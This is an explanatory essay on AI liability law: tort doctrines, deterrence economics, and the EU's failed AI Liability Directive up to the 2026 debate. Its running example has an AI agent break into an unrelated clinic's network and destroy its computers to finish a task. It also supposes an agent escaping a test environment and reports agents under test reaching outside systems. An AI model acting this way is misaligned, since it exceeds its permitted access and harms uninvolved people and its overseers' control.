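# Why AI liability laws stall while safety rules advance

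## Paying for harm afterwards and setting rules beforehand

AI liability law determines who pays when an AI system injures someone or damages their property. It is one of two main ways a government can push the companies that build these systems to be careful. The other is to set duties that a company must meet before anything goes wrong, such as testing a system, publishing information about it or getting approval to sell it. Lawyers call the first approach ex post liability and the second ex ante rules. Victims usually enforce liability by suing, while public authorities usually enforce ex ante rules through inspections and fines.

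Between 2022 and the middle of 2026, legislatures in Europe and the United States adopted many AI rules that apply before any harm occurs, while most bills to create new liability failed. The best-known failure is the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 to make claims for harm caused by AI easier to prove and withdrew in 2025. A 2025 California law requires frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to adopt safety frameworks and report serious incidents, whether or not anyone can show a loss.

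### One accident under three kinds of liability

Most liability for accidents comes from tort law, which lets one person sue another for causing harm even if they have no contract. Each US state has its own tort law, which judges have largely made by deciding cases. An injured person might sue an AI developer for negligence, strict liability or product liability, and each claim requires different proof.

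Suppose a freight company asks an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal with little supervision, to clear a backlog in its booking software. Looking for a faster way to do this, the agent exploits a security flaw to get into the network of a dental clinic that has no dealings with the freight company or the agent's developer. It overwrites the firmware of forty computers there, leaving them permanently unable to start. The clinic sues the developer.

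Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The clinic has to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of loss the law recognises. Duty is the easiest of these to prove. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and owes it to anyone their activity foreseeably puts at risk. The clinic would have a weaker claim if the agent had defrauded it without harming its machines. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a study of how American courts might treat such cases, points out that negligence law protects people from purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances.

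Breach depends on what a reasonable developer would have done, for example whether it would have tested if its agent would break into other people's networks. A court will hear experts, consult precedent and give heavy weight to any departure from the industry's safety standards. If the developer broke a statute meant to prevent this sort of harm, the court may treat the violation as conclusive proof of breach. Rules set beforehand can therefore make negligence claims easier to win. A developer that obeyed them can still be found negligent, because courts generally treat compliance as a minimum unless the legislature has said otherwise.

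Causation is hard to prove because the clinic must show that the agent would not have wrecked the computers if the developer had been careful. If the fault was a missing safety test, the clinic must show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed the agent or held it back. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued that this may be difficult to prove because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that judges have faced the same difficulty in other cases and relaxed the burden of proof. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. This answers Weil's concern, but it depends on judges choosing to extend the doctrine to software.

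The clinic would have a harder case if a criminal had directed the agent to break in, because the developer would argue that the criminal caused the damage. Courts tend to accept that defence when the misuse was unforeseeable, which could be hard to show because AI companies have publicly warned about misuse of their models. But van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to disagree, as they have over whether gun manufacturers are liable for shootings.

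Under strict liability, the clinic would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives two examples: people can recover damages when rubble from nearby blasting strikes them, or when a neighbour's pet tiger bites off a hand, even if the blaster or the owner took reasonable precautions. The clinic would still have to prove that the agent caused the damage and persuade the court that developing or releasing such agents is an "abnormally dangerous" activity. Courts consider the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and its value to society. They rarely add to the list of such activities, which includes storing explosives in populated areas and keeping wild animals, and they typically refuse to apply the doctrine to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their possession.

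Weil would extend strict liability to frontier AI. Ramakrishnan objects to a general rule with the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and empty it. Strict liability for all misuse would make the developer pay for the theft, even though the model only taught programming well. This is a strong objection to a blanket rule, but a weaker one to a rule limited to agents that do the breaking in themselves, as in the clinic's case.

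Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm that a defective product causes. The clinic must prove that the agent is a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If the defect is a manufacturing defect, meaning that one item departs from its intended design, it doesn't matter how careful the manufacturer was. For a design defect, many courts weigh the design's risks against its usefulness, which comes close to a negligence inquiry. Others ask whether the product was less safe than consumers would expect. Software does not fit neatly into these categories. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, so that the claimant would not have to argue about the design.

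The clinic would first have to show that the agent is a product. Haykel (2025) reports in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that American courts have usually classed stand-alone software as a service. Some recent appellate decisions have treated apps and online platforms as products, however, and Ramakrishnan considers the question open. Product liability also probably doesn't cover models that haven't been sold, and frontier developers run their strongest models internally before selling them, if they sell them at all. If the agent had escaped from the developer's own test environment, there would have been no sale and probably no product claim, though the clinic could still sue for negligence.

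### How the prospect of paying changes a developer's decisions

Compensation is one purpose of these rules. The other is deterrence, and economists have worked out fairly exactly when it succeeds. In the model that the Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out, a company spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. Society does best when the company picks the x that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

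x + p(x)h

Under strict liability, a company that always pays in full for the harm it causes bears both the cost of precautions and the expected cost of that harm. Its private costs then match society's, so self-interest leads it to take the right level of care.

Suppose a developer's model has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $4 million a year would cut that chance to 1%. The precaution would lower the damages the developer expects to pay from $20 million a year to $10 million. The $10 million saving is more than the $4 million cost, so the developer takes the precaution.

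Now suppose that victims win only 30% of the time, perhaps because they cannot trace the harm to the model. Expected damages are $6 million without the precaution and $3 million with it. The precaution now saves the developer $3 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer doesn't take it. The danger is the same, and society would still gain $6 million a year from the precaution. On these figures, the developer takes the precaution only if victims win more than 40% of the time.

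Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, writes the diluted incentive as

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where q is the chance that a victim sues and y is what the company owns. (In the example, q stands for the chance that victims win.) The last term is there because nobody can pay out more than they have. A developer certain to lose every case, but with only $300 million to its name, would also save just $3 million and skip the precaution. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

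Negligence works better in this example. A developer that takes the precaution has been careful, so it owes nothing even if the accident happens. One that skips it faces expected damages of $20 million if victims always win, or $6 million if they win 30% of the time. Both figures exceed the precaution's $4 million cost, so the developer takes it in either case. It would skip the precaution only if the victims' chances of winning fell below 20%.

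To gain this advantage, courts need more information. Under strict liability, a court needs to know only what the harm was and who caused it. Under negligence, it must also determine which precautions were worth taking and whether the defendant took them. If a court cannot observe a precaution, it cannot require it, and negligence law gives the developer no reason to take it. Much of what makes an AI model safe or dangerous happens in training runs and internal tests that outsiders do not see.

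Negligence also leaves some harm uncompensated. The careful developer in the example still imposes $10 million a year of expected harm on other people, and because it pays for none of that harm, it may release more models, or release them more widely, than it should. Strict liability would correct this. But Ramakrishnan worries that making developers bear every cost could lead them to hold back models that do more good than harm, because they do not capture all the benefits their models bring to the public. Which error is larger is an empirical question.

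### When rules work better than lawsuits

If liability worked perfectly, there would be little need for safety regulation. Economists asking whether liability or regulation better suits an activity usually start from Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), which lists four considerations: whether the public authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the private party could pay for the harm, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

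At first sight, liability seems better suited to AI than regulation because companies know more about their own risks. A regulator that cannot see how risky each company is has to set one standard for all of them. In Shavell's model, the best single standard suits a company of average risk, so safer companies spend too much on care and more dangerous ones spend too little. Under liability, each company decides how much care to take and can act on what it knows. Frontier developers know far more about their models than any government does, and van der Merwe and colleagues give the gap in technical competence as one reason to keep tort law even where regulation exists.

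But developers' knowledge is also incomplete, because they are still discovering what their models can do, sometimes after release. A company that underestimates a danger will take too little care even if it expects to pay for every accident. Ramakrishnan adds that liability can discourage a company from looking for risks. An internal study that reveals a risk may later help a plaintiff prove causation. It may also show that the company knew of the danger, exposing it to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish serious misconduct. This weakens the case for liability more than it would in an industry like car manufacturing, where safety regulators can order recalls and investigations.

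A frontier developer can easily pay to replace forty computers, but it could not pay for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people. Damages beyond what it can pay give it no further incentive to prevent harm. For harms on that scale, this is a strong reason to set rules beforehand.

The chance that a developer will escape suit also favours rules, though less consistently. Shavell had in mind pollution and health hazards, where harm is hard to trace or spread thinly over many people. Some AI harms are similar. If a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, and interference in an election gives no single voter a claim for damages. Even a victim who suspects AI may not know whom to sue, because the model may have passed through several companies before reaching the user. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can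 keep logs, but if anyone can download the model, a victim may be unable to show which model an attacker used. A developer could therefore reduce its chance of being sued by making its model downloadable, which is the riskier form of release. Other AI harms leave an obvious victim and a full written record, as when a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice.

Liability is normally cheaper to administer than regulation, because a regulator must examine careful and careless companies alike, while courts and lawyers are needed only when someone has been hurt and brings a claim. This advantage is small for frontier AI. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so supervising them all costs little compared with the harm at stake, and a lawsuit over how a company trained and tested a model would need expensive expert evidence. Tort cases can also take years to reach judgment, and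 most settle first, leaving no ruling to guide other developers. Liability has a stronger advantage for the many businesses that build ordinary products on top of these models, since no agency could inspect them all.

Shavell concluded that society had, broadly speaking, chosen sensibly in leaving the typical accident mainly to liability and directly regulating major hazards to health and the environment. AI can cause both kinds of harm. The clinic's broken computers resemble a typical accident, while an AI-assisted attack on a power grid is a major hazard. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they could have only one, but neither they nor Shavell thinks a government has to choose, and in Shavell's model using both is often best.

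### What remains when a liability bill fails

Tort law applies to new technologies without new legislation. The duty to take reasonable care already covers AI developers, as it covers drivers and builders, and people were suing AI companies under it while lawmakers were still debating AI bills. When a liability bill fails, this existing liability remains. But if a legislature rejects a duty to test models before release, courts may still hold a developer liable for not testing only after someone has suffered harm and sued.

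Scholars disagree about how much protection existing law gives. Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Herbosch thinks existing doctrine fits AI agents fairly well but needs refinement in places, and points out that courts have long handled uncertain causation in medical malpractice cases. Tran (2026) is much less confident, arguing in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that opaque systems and long supply chains put claimants at a systematic disadvantage. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, took up the subject in 2024, when there were few decided cases to test either view. Courts often follow the institute's statements of the law. In its *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project, it is drafting principles for physical injury and property damage to guide courts where no statute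 applies.

A new liability statute would therefore change the terms on which victims sue. It could replace negligence with strict liability, or declare software to be a product. It could create a rebuttable presumption, under which the court treats a fact such as causation as proved unless the defendant disproves it. It could also give people a private right of action, which lets them sue under the statute themselves instead of leaving enforcement to officials. For the developer in the example, any change that raised victims' chances from 30% to 50% would make the $4 million precaution worth buying under strict liability. Legislatures can also protect companies by granting them a liability shield, which blocks some or all suits, often on condition that the companies meet set standards.

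The failure of so many liability bills raises two questions. The first, a political one, is why legislatures that were willing to impose new duties on AI companies so often declined to make those companies easier to sue. The second is whether the failures matter for safety, given that developers already face negligence claims and that liability is weakest against the largest harms. Research has not settled the second question. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, surveyed 24 experts in AI technology and policy because it remained unclear how well any of the available legal measures would work against catastrophic harm.

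## Europe designs an AI liability regime, 2017 to 2022

In February 2017 the European Parliament, in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), asked the European Commission to propose legislation on robots and AI, and thought it appropriate to start with liability, the question of who pays for harm. The Parliament had to ask because in the European Union the Commission, the executive, drafts legislation, which the Parliament and the national governments then amend and vote on. The Commission did not produce an AI liability bill until September 2022. By then it had dropped strict liability and compulsory insurance, which had become the Parliament's main demands.

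In 2017 the Parliament asked the Commission to decide between strict liability and a "risk management" approach, which would place liability on whoever could minimise the risk and deal with its effects. It favoured compulsory insurance, as for cars, with a fund for victims whom no insurance covered. It also asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would themselves owe compensation. It insisted that, except for property damage, the law should not limit what victims could recover merely because a machine had harmed them.

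In 2018, the Commission set up a group of outside experts, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the group rejected the idea of electronic persons, reasoning that an existing person or company can and should answer for any harm a machine does. It found that national laws already gave victims basic protection, but expected some people with good claims to go uncompensated because AI systems are complex, hard to predict and likely to change after sale.

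The experts' main remedy was strict liability for the operator of any technology that exposes the public to an increased risk, such as AI-driven robots in public spaces. They defined the operator as the person who controls the risk and benefits from the technology, whether or not that person owns it. A company that keeps updating a delivery robot's software may control the risk more than the shop that sends the robot out. In that case, the experts would have made the software company liable. Their approach could therefore have covered AI developers that keep running and updating a model after customers start using it.

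The experts wanted to ease the victim's burden of proof for harm that remained under fault-based liability. Producers would build logging into their systems where appropriate. If the logs were missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to them, a court would presume the facts the victim needed the logs to prove. A company that broke a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm might also have to prove that the breach did not cause it. The Commission later adopted narrower versions of both ideas.

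### The Parliament asks for strict liability

In 2020 the Parliament wrote a draft law of its own. The first version came in May from Axel Voss (2020), a German conservative. *Strict liability rules for high-risk Artificial Intelligence systems* (2020), the announcement by his party's group in the Parliament, the EPP Group, gave self-driving cars and parcel delivery drones as examples. Voss would have applied strict liability only to the "deployer", the person who decides to use the system. Companies that support the system in the background would have stayed under the same rules as manufacturers.

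Other members extended strict liability to those background companies, unless product liability law already covered them. The European Parliament adopted the resulting resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The resolution had the full text of a regulation attached, a law that would apply directly in every member state.

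Under this draft, the operator of a high-risk AI system would pay for deaths, injuries and property damage that the system caused, even if the operator had taken care or the system had acted autonomously. The operator's main defence would be force majeure, an extraordinary event outside its control. It would also have to carry enough insurance to cover its liability.

The members defined a high-risk system as one whose autonomous operation had significant potential to harm people at random and in ways beyond what anyone could reasonably expect. An annex was supposed to list every such system, but they left it blank. They also conceded that such technology was still very rare. So nobody could tell which companies would face strict liability in the law's first years.

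AI systems outside the list would stay under fault-based liability, but courts would presume that the operator was at fault unless the operator proved otherwise, for example by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed the available updates. Because this presumption covered every unlisted system, it might have helped more victims than strict liability.

Despite its position in 2017, the Parliament also capped damages. An operator would pay at most €2 million for death or injury, and €1 million for property damage or for serious non-physical harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. Voss had proposed €10 million and €2 million, shared among all the victims of one incident. The final text is less clear about whether victims share the maximum. Its limits refer to "an affected person", but it keeps a clause that reduces each victim's payment when the combined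 total exceeds the maximum. If the maximum covered the whole incident, the families of ten people killed by a falling drone would share €2 million, or €200,000 per family.

The caps limited how much insurance operators had to buy, and the members worried that uncertainty about the risks would make premiums prohibitively high. But the caps also weakened deterrence where the harm was greatest, as a company's limited assets do in Shavell's formula.

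### Why the AI Act came first

The Commission had planned to legislate on liability as well as safety. Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems* reports that the Commission's work programme in October 2020 still listed liability among the subjects of its AI legislation, alongside security, fundamental rights and data. But in April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which sets duties that apply before any harm, without an accompanying liability law. A plan it published the same day scheduled liability measures for 2022. In June, the Commission's *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and circular economy* (2021) set a target of early 2022 for a proposal, with one department leading on product liability and another on liability for AI. The Commission missed that target by about six months.

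Liability was easier to postpone because victims were not yet bringing cases to court. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) said the Commission knew of no judgments that illustrated the problems it wanted to solve, since the AI systems most likely to strain liability law were mostly not yet on the market. Agreement was also harder to reach because each of the 27 member states has its own tort law. The Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) acknowledged that long legal traditions make governments reluctant to coordinate reforms of private law.

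The Commission also made its liability proposal depend on the AI Act. The proposal took its definitions from the Act, treated certain breaches of the Act as fault, and gave victims a way to obtain records that the Act required companies to keep. The Act therefore had to come first, and any delay to it would also delay the liability rules. The Commission had an alternative in the Parliament's 2020 text, which had its own definition of high risk and could have become law without the AI Act.

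### The proposal of September 2022

On 28 September 2022 the Commission published two proposals. One extended Europe's no-fault law on defective products to software, and became the new Product Liability Directive in 2024. The other, the AI Liability Directive, dealt with claims based on fault. It would have required member states to change their national laws, while letting them keep rules more favourable to victims.

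The Commission had considered easing the victim's burden of proof, easing it and also introducing strict liability for certain risky uses, or easing it first and reconsidering strict liability later. It chose the third option. Member states would have had two years to change their laws, and the Commission another five to report on whether Europe needed strict liability and compulsory insurance.

A public consultation on the subject had drawn 233 responses. Consumer groups, academic institutions and individual citizens strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses that responded considered strict liability disproportionate. The European Commission's own reasons for waiting were that national legal traditions differed and that the products that could endanger the public at large were not yet widely available. Limited availability is a weak argument against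 having a rule, because strict liability for products that nobody sells costs companies little, and companies can plan for a rule that exists before they enter the market. It is a better argument against deciding yet which products to cover, a decision the Parliament had avoided by leaving its annex blank.

The Commission also dropped the Parliament's presumption of fault, so victims would normally have to prove fault themselves. It explained in its *Questions and answers* (2022) that reversing the burden of proof would expose companies to higher liability risks and might hamper innovation, so it chose rebuttable presumptions as "the least interventionist tool".

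This caution fitted the Commission's main argument for the directive, that clearer liability rules would help companies adopt AI. In a 2020 survey, 43% of European companies that planned to use AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle. The Commission estimated that its proposal would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025.

The directive went further than the Parliament's plan in some respects. It had no caps, covered any harm that national law compensates (which in some countries includes discrimination and purely financial loss), and applied to anyone at fault, not only to operators.

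### An injured patient's claim

Article 3 of the proposal would have helped victims obtain evidence, and Article 4 would have helped them connect a company's fault to what its AI system did.

Suppose a hospital gives a diabetic patient an insulin pump whose AI software sets each dose without a nurse's approval. One night the pump delivers far too much insulin, and she suffers brain damage. She has kidney disease, which can reduce the amount of insulin a person needs, and she suspects the developer trained the software on too few patients with the disease. She sues the developer for negligence, though she might also have a product liability claim. Assume the software counts as a high-risk system under the AI Act.

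Her medical records establish the injury, but ordinary national law also requires her to prove fault and causation. To prove fault, she needs the developer's records of its training data. The AI Act requires developers to document their high-risk systems but gives injured people no right to see the documents. Some courts hold missing records against the party that should have kept them, as they have in medical malpractice cases, but she cannot count on a court doing so.

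To prove causation, she has to show that better training data would have led the software to give a safe dose. How sure the court must be depends on the country. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies explained that common law countries require a probability above 50%, while most of the code-based systems of continental Europe traditionally require something close to certainty. If her expert witness puts the probability at 70%, she could recover full damages in Ireland and nothing in a country with the stricter standard.

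Under the Commission's proposal, she would first ask the developer for its records. If it refused, she could seek a court order under Article 3 even before suing for damages, as long as she had enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court could order the developer to disclose only what was necessary and proportionate, and would have to consider its trade secrets. Refusing her initial request would not count against the developer. But if it disobeyed a court order after she had sued, the court would presume it had breached the duty at issue. The developer could rebut this with evidence that it had met that duty.

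Suppose the developer complies, and its records show hardly any patients with kidney disease. Article 4 would let the court presume that the developer's fault caused the AI's output, in this case the excessive dose, if the patient met three conditions.

The patient would have to establish a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. Against the provider of a high-risk system, only breaches of the AI Act's requirements on training data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and prompt correction of a system that does not comply would count. The court would also consider what the provider had done to manage risks. The patient could rely on the gap in the training data if it fell short of the Act's quality standards, but not on a failure to file documents with a regulator.

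She would also have to show that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the dose. This is much easier than proving what the software would have done with better data. If the developer had neglected data on kidney patients and the software then gave a kidney patient an overdose, a court would probably find that the breach met this test.

The remaining condition was proof that the dose caused her brain damage, and the proposal did not help her prove this. If an earlier stroke could have caused the damage, she would need medical evidence to persuade the court that the insulin caused it.

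If she met all three conditions, she would win unless the developer disproved the connection between its training data and the dose. It might do so by showing, for example, that a broken glucose sensor would have caused the same overdose however well the developer had trained the software. In a country that requires near certainty, her expert's estimate of 70% would probably now be enough to shift the burden of proof to the developer.

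The developer could also block the presumption by showing that the victim had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the connection herself. The European Commission thought this exception would encourage companies to keep good records and disclose them. But it could have hurt victims, because records can show which data a developer used without explaining why the software chose a particular dose. Courts would have had to decide when the records were good enough.

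Under the Parliament's 2020 plan, the patient could have sued the hospital as the pump's operator. If the annex had listed such pumps, she would have had to prove only that the AI system caused her injury, and the hospital's compulsory insurance would have covered damages up to the cap. If the annex had not listed them, the hospital would have had to prove that it was careful. Under the Commission's proposal, she would have had to prove that the hospital was at fault, for example that it had ignored the instructions or failed to monitor the pump.

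The Commission's proposal would have given less help to people harmed by AI systems outside the high-risk category. They could not have obtained a disclosure order under Article 3, and a court could have presumed causation only if it considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove. The dental clinic whose computers an AI agent destroyed would probably have been in this position, since the agent was clearing a backlog of freight bookings, which is not a high-risk use. The clinic would have had to prove the developer's fault without an Article 3 order.

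The Commission also excluded harm that a person causes after taking an AI system's advice. If the pump's software had only recommended the dose and a nurse had decided to give it, the patient could not have used the directive. The Commission reasoned that such harm is no harder to trace than harm in cases without AI. That is plausible for a claim against the nurse but less convincing for one against the developer, because the patient would still have to show that poor training data produced the bad recommendation. Similarly, a job applicant could have relied on the directive in a discrimination claim if software had rejected her automatically, but not if a recruiter had read the software's score and then decided to reject her.

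## One European liability law passes and another is withdrawn, 2022 to 2025

On 28 September 2022, the Commission proposed two liability laws to help people harmed by AI. One updated Europe's 1985 no-fault law on defective products. The European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions, as Parltrack's *Liability for defective products* records, and it entered into force that December as the new Product Liability Directive. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would still have required victims to prove fault. It was less demanding for companies in that respect, yet it never reached a vote of the full Parliament.

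### The wait behind the AI Act

The Parliament's legal affairs committee handled the AI Liability Directive. Its rapporteur, the member who steers a bill through the Parliament, was Axel Voss, who had drafted the 2020 plan for strict liability. The committee suspended work until legislators had finished the AI Act, on which the directive depended. In July 2024 the European Commission sent the Parliament and the member governments a version that matched the Act's final wording. Sasdelli writes in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* that this version also placed more responsibility on companies that deploy AI systems.

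The directive also needed approval from the Council, where national ministers vote on EU laws. Sasdelli, who advises companies on EU law-making, says governments generally lacked interest from the start. Their officials held only preliminary talks. By late 2024 the governments had also approved the new Product Liability Directive, and LexBlog reported that many of them questioned whether they needed a second liability law. Voss had acknowledged the overlap in July, but thought the product law left enough loopholes to justify continuing with the AI directive.

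The Parliament's legal affairs committee had meanwhile requested a second impact assessment from outside the Commission. *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, by the law professor Philipp Hacker (2024), found that the Commission had not fully explored its options and had cut short its analysis of costs and benefits, especially for strict liability. Hacker wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and ordinary software, and recommended turning it into a directly applicable regulation. The assessment supported Voss's view that Europe needed a law, but Hacker wanted a more ambitious one than the text governments were already reluctant to discuss.

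The Parliament's internal market committee, which had to give an opinion on the directive, opposed it. Its rapporteur, Kosma Złotowski of the conservative ECR group, called the directive "premature and unnecessary" in a draft opinion of January 2025. At the committee's debate on 28 January, he argued for waiting to see how the new product law worked. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, said that many of the people she had consulted knew of no case that existing law would not cover. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that Social Democrats and the radical left supported the directive.

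Hahn's objection was hard to answer because the Commission had conceded much the same point in 2022. A law written ahead of a technology will always lack cases, but supporters could cite few actual victims.

Voss told the same meeting that the directive could bring together 27 national liability laws, though he would consider dropping it if it added no value for businesses, consumers or governments. A week earlier he had set out a timetable for adopting it by February 2026. He opened a six-week consultation on 3 February 2025 (Inside Global Tech, *The Future of the AI Liability Directive*, 2025). Eight days later the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal.

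### "No foreseeable agreement"

The Commission made the announcement in a short entry in an annex to its 2025 work programme, adopted on 11 February. Its stated reason was "No foreseeable agreement", as quoted in the IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. The Commission added that it would assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach.

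The Parliament could keep working on the text for another six months. On 20 May the internal market committee voted 32 to 15 to reject it, as Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"* reports. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and made it official on 6 October 2025. The notice, the European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), lists the directive with more than two dozen other abandoned proposals, some over ten years old.

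The Commission's reason for withdrawing the directive was a forecast, since neither the Parliament nor the Council had yet adopted a position. Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, had expressed interest in continuing. But the forecast was reasonable, because the directive's opponents in the internal market committee included the liberal Renew group, the far-right Patriots and the EPP, Voss's own centre-right group. Together with the ECR, these groups held well over half the seats in the Parliament.

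Voss blamed lobbyists, telling the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that large technology companies feared being held accountable for harm and that the Commission had given in to them. The industry welcomed the decision. The Computer & Communications Industry Association Europe, which represents technology companies, urged the Commission to go further and concentrate on simplifying existing rules. Industry representatives also argued that the new product law already dealt with liability, according to Euronews (2025). The companies got what they wanted, but this doesn't show that their lobbying decided the matter, because many governments also thought the product law already dealt with liability.

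Consumer and civil society groups asked the Commission to start work on new rules immediately. Their *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025), dated 7 April, gives the example of a customer discriminated against by an insurance company's AI system. The groups wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect the customer to prove that this system caused the harm. They wanted any replacement to include liability without fault, which the withdrawn directive had not offered.

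The groups also argued, as did Voss, that liability would burden companies less than the AI Act does, because a company has nothing to comply with before it sells a system and pays only if the system causes harm. Liability does have lower compliance costs, but a company that expects to be sued will still spend money on insurance, lawyers and precautions, and liability law is partly meant to encourage those precautions.

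### The Paris speech

US Vice President JD Vance attacked European technology regulation at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, the day the Commission adopted its programme. *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025) connected the two events and reported that the Commission had added the directive to its withdrawal list in the final version of the programme. If earlier drafts did not list the directive for withdrawal, the Commission decided late, and American pressure could have contributed.

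Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied this in an interview with the *Financial Times* that week. Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump* reports that she said the Commission wanted to make Europe more competitive by cutting bureaucracy. On 18 February, however, Commission official Ioana Mazilescu told the internal market committee that the main reason was the difficulty of the file.

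These denials are weak evidence, since the Commission would hardly have admitted to yielding to Washington. The timing is stronger evidence. Governments had been indifferent since 2022, and Złotowski's draft opinion and the hostile committee debate came before the speech. The Commission also adopted its programme on the day of the speech, which left little time to change it in response. Earlier American pressure is harder to rule out.

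In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Cristina Frattone accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission but thinks the directive's prospects were already poor. The evidence supports her view, since the proposal had too few supporters to pass. Pressure from Washington probably affected, at most, when the Commission gave up on it.

### Would the directive have made the law more uniform?

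Virkkunen gave the legal affairs committee a further reason on 9 April. She argued that the directive would not have created one set of rules, because each country writes a directive into its own law differently. She preferred regulations and wanted to implement the AI Act fully before proposing anything new (Kroet, 2025, *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*).

She was right about this directive. It would have let countries keep rules more favourable to victims and left them to define fault and the duty of care. Frattone points out that companies would still have needed experts in each country's tort law and concludes that the withdrawal hurt victims more than businesses.

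Critics replied that the law would be even more fragmented without a directive. In *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks*, Lagodinsky (2025) wrote that companies could not know which of 27 legal frameworks they would face, or how inventively a judge would apply it. Lagodinsky, a German Green who sat on the legal affairs committee, also denied that other laws filled the gap. The AI Act sets out how companies should avoid harm but not who pays for it, and the product law leaves out much of the harm that AI can do.

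Virkkunen's reasoning is also a better argument for a regulation than for having no law. The Commission did not propose a regulation, although Hacker had recommended one five months before the withdrawal and the Brussels think tank CEPS (2025) called for one two weeks after it.

The cost of fragmentation is uncertain. The lawyer Peter Craddock told the IAPP that national differences do not usually lead to very different outcomes. Economic estimates vary too widely to be much help. CEPS cited a 2020 study for the Parliament that put the gain from new AI liability rules at up to €498.3 billion, hundreds of times the Commission's estimate for its own directive. The larger figure covers the whole economy and includes broader effects such as fewer accidents.

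### Attempts to bring it back

In April 2025 Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had helped negotiate the AI Act, wrote to the Commission asking it to update the directive and include it in a package of digital reforms due at the end of the year (Agence Europe, *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive*). The Commission went ahead with the withdrawal.

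*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a July 2025 study for the European Parliament, found that neither the withdrawn directive nor the new product law dealt adequately with high-risk AI, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. The study recommended a separate strict liability regime for "physical or virtual harm" from such systems, possibly as a regulation. This was close to what the Parliament had requested in 2020, but the study did not bind the Parliament, which by then had more members opposed to new regulation.

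On 3 December 2025, the Parliament's legal affairs committee decided by an overwhelming majority not to challenge the withdrawal before the EU's Court of Justice. *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) attributes the result mainly to centre-right opposition. Progressive members also held back to avoid harming a separate lawsuit over the Commission's withdrawal of a patent bill. Frattone had expected the court to uphold the withdrawal of the liability directive if the Commission justified it adequately.

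The question returned in autumn 2026, after AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to the systems of outside organisations. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Uuk said that several members of the Parliament, including Voss and Benifei, saw gaps in the law that left the public and European businesses not fully protected from such experiments.

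In a debate on 22 October, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted them to cover the development and testing of AI as well as its sale (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules.

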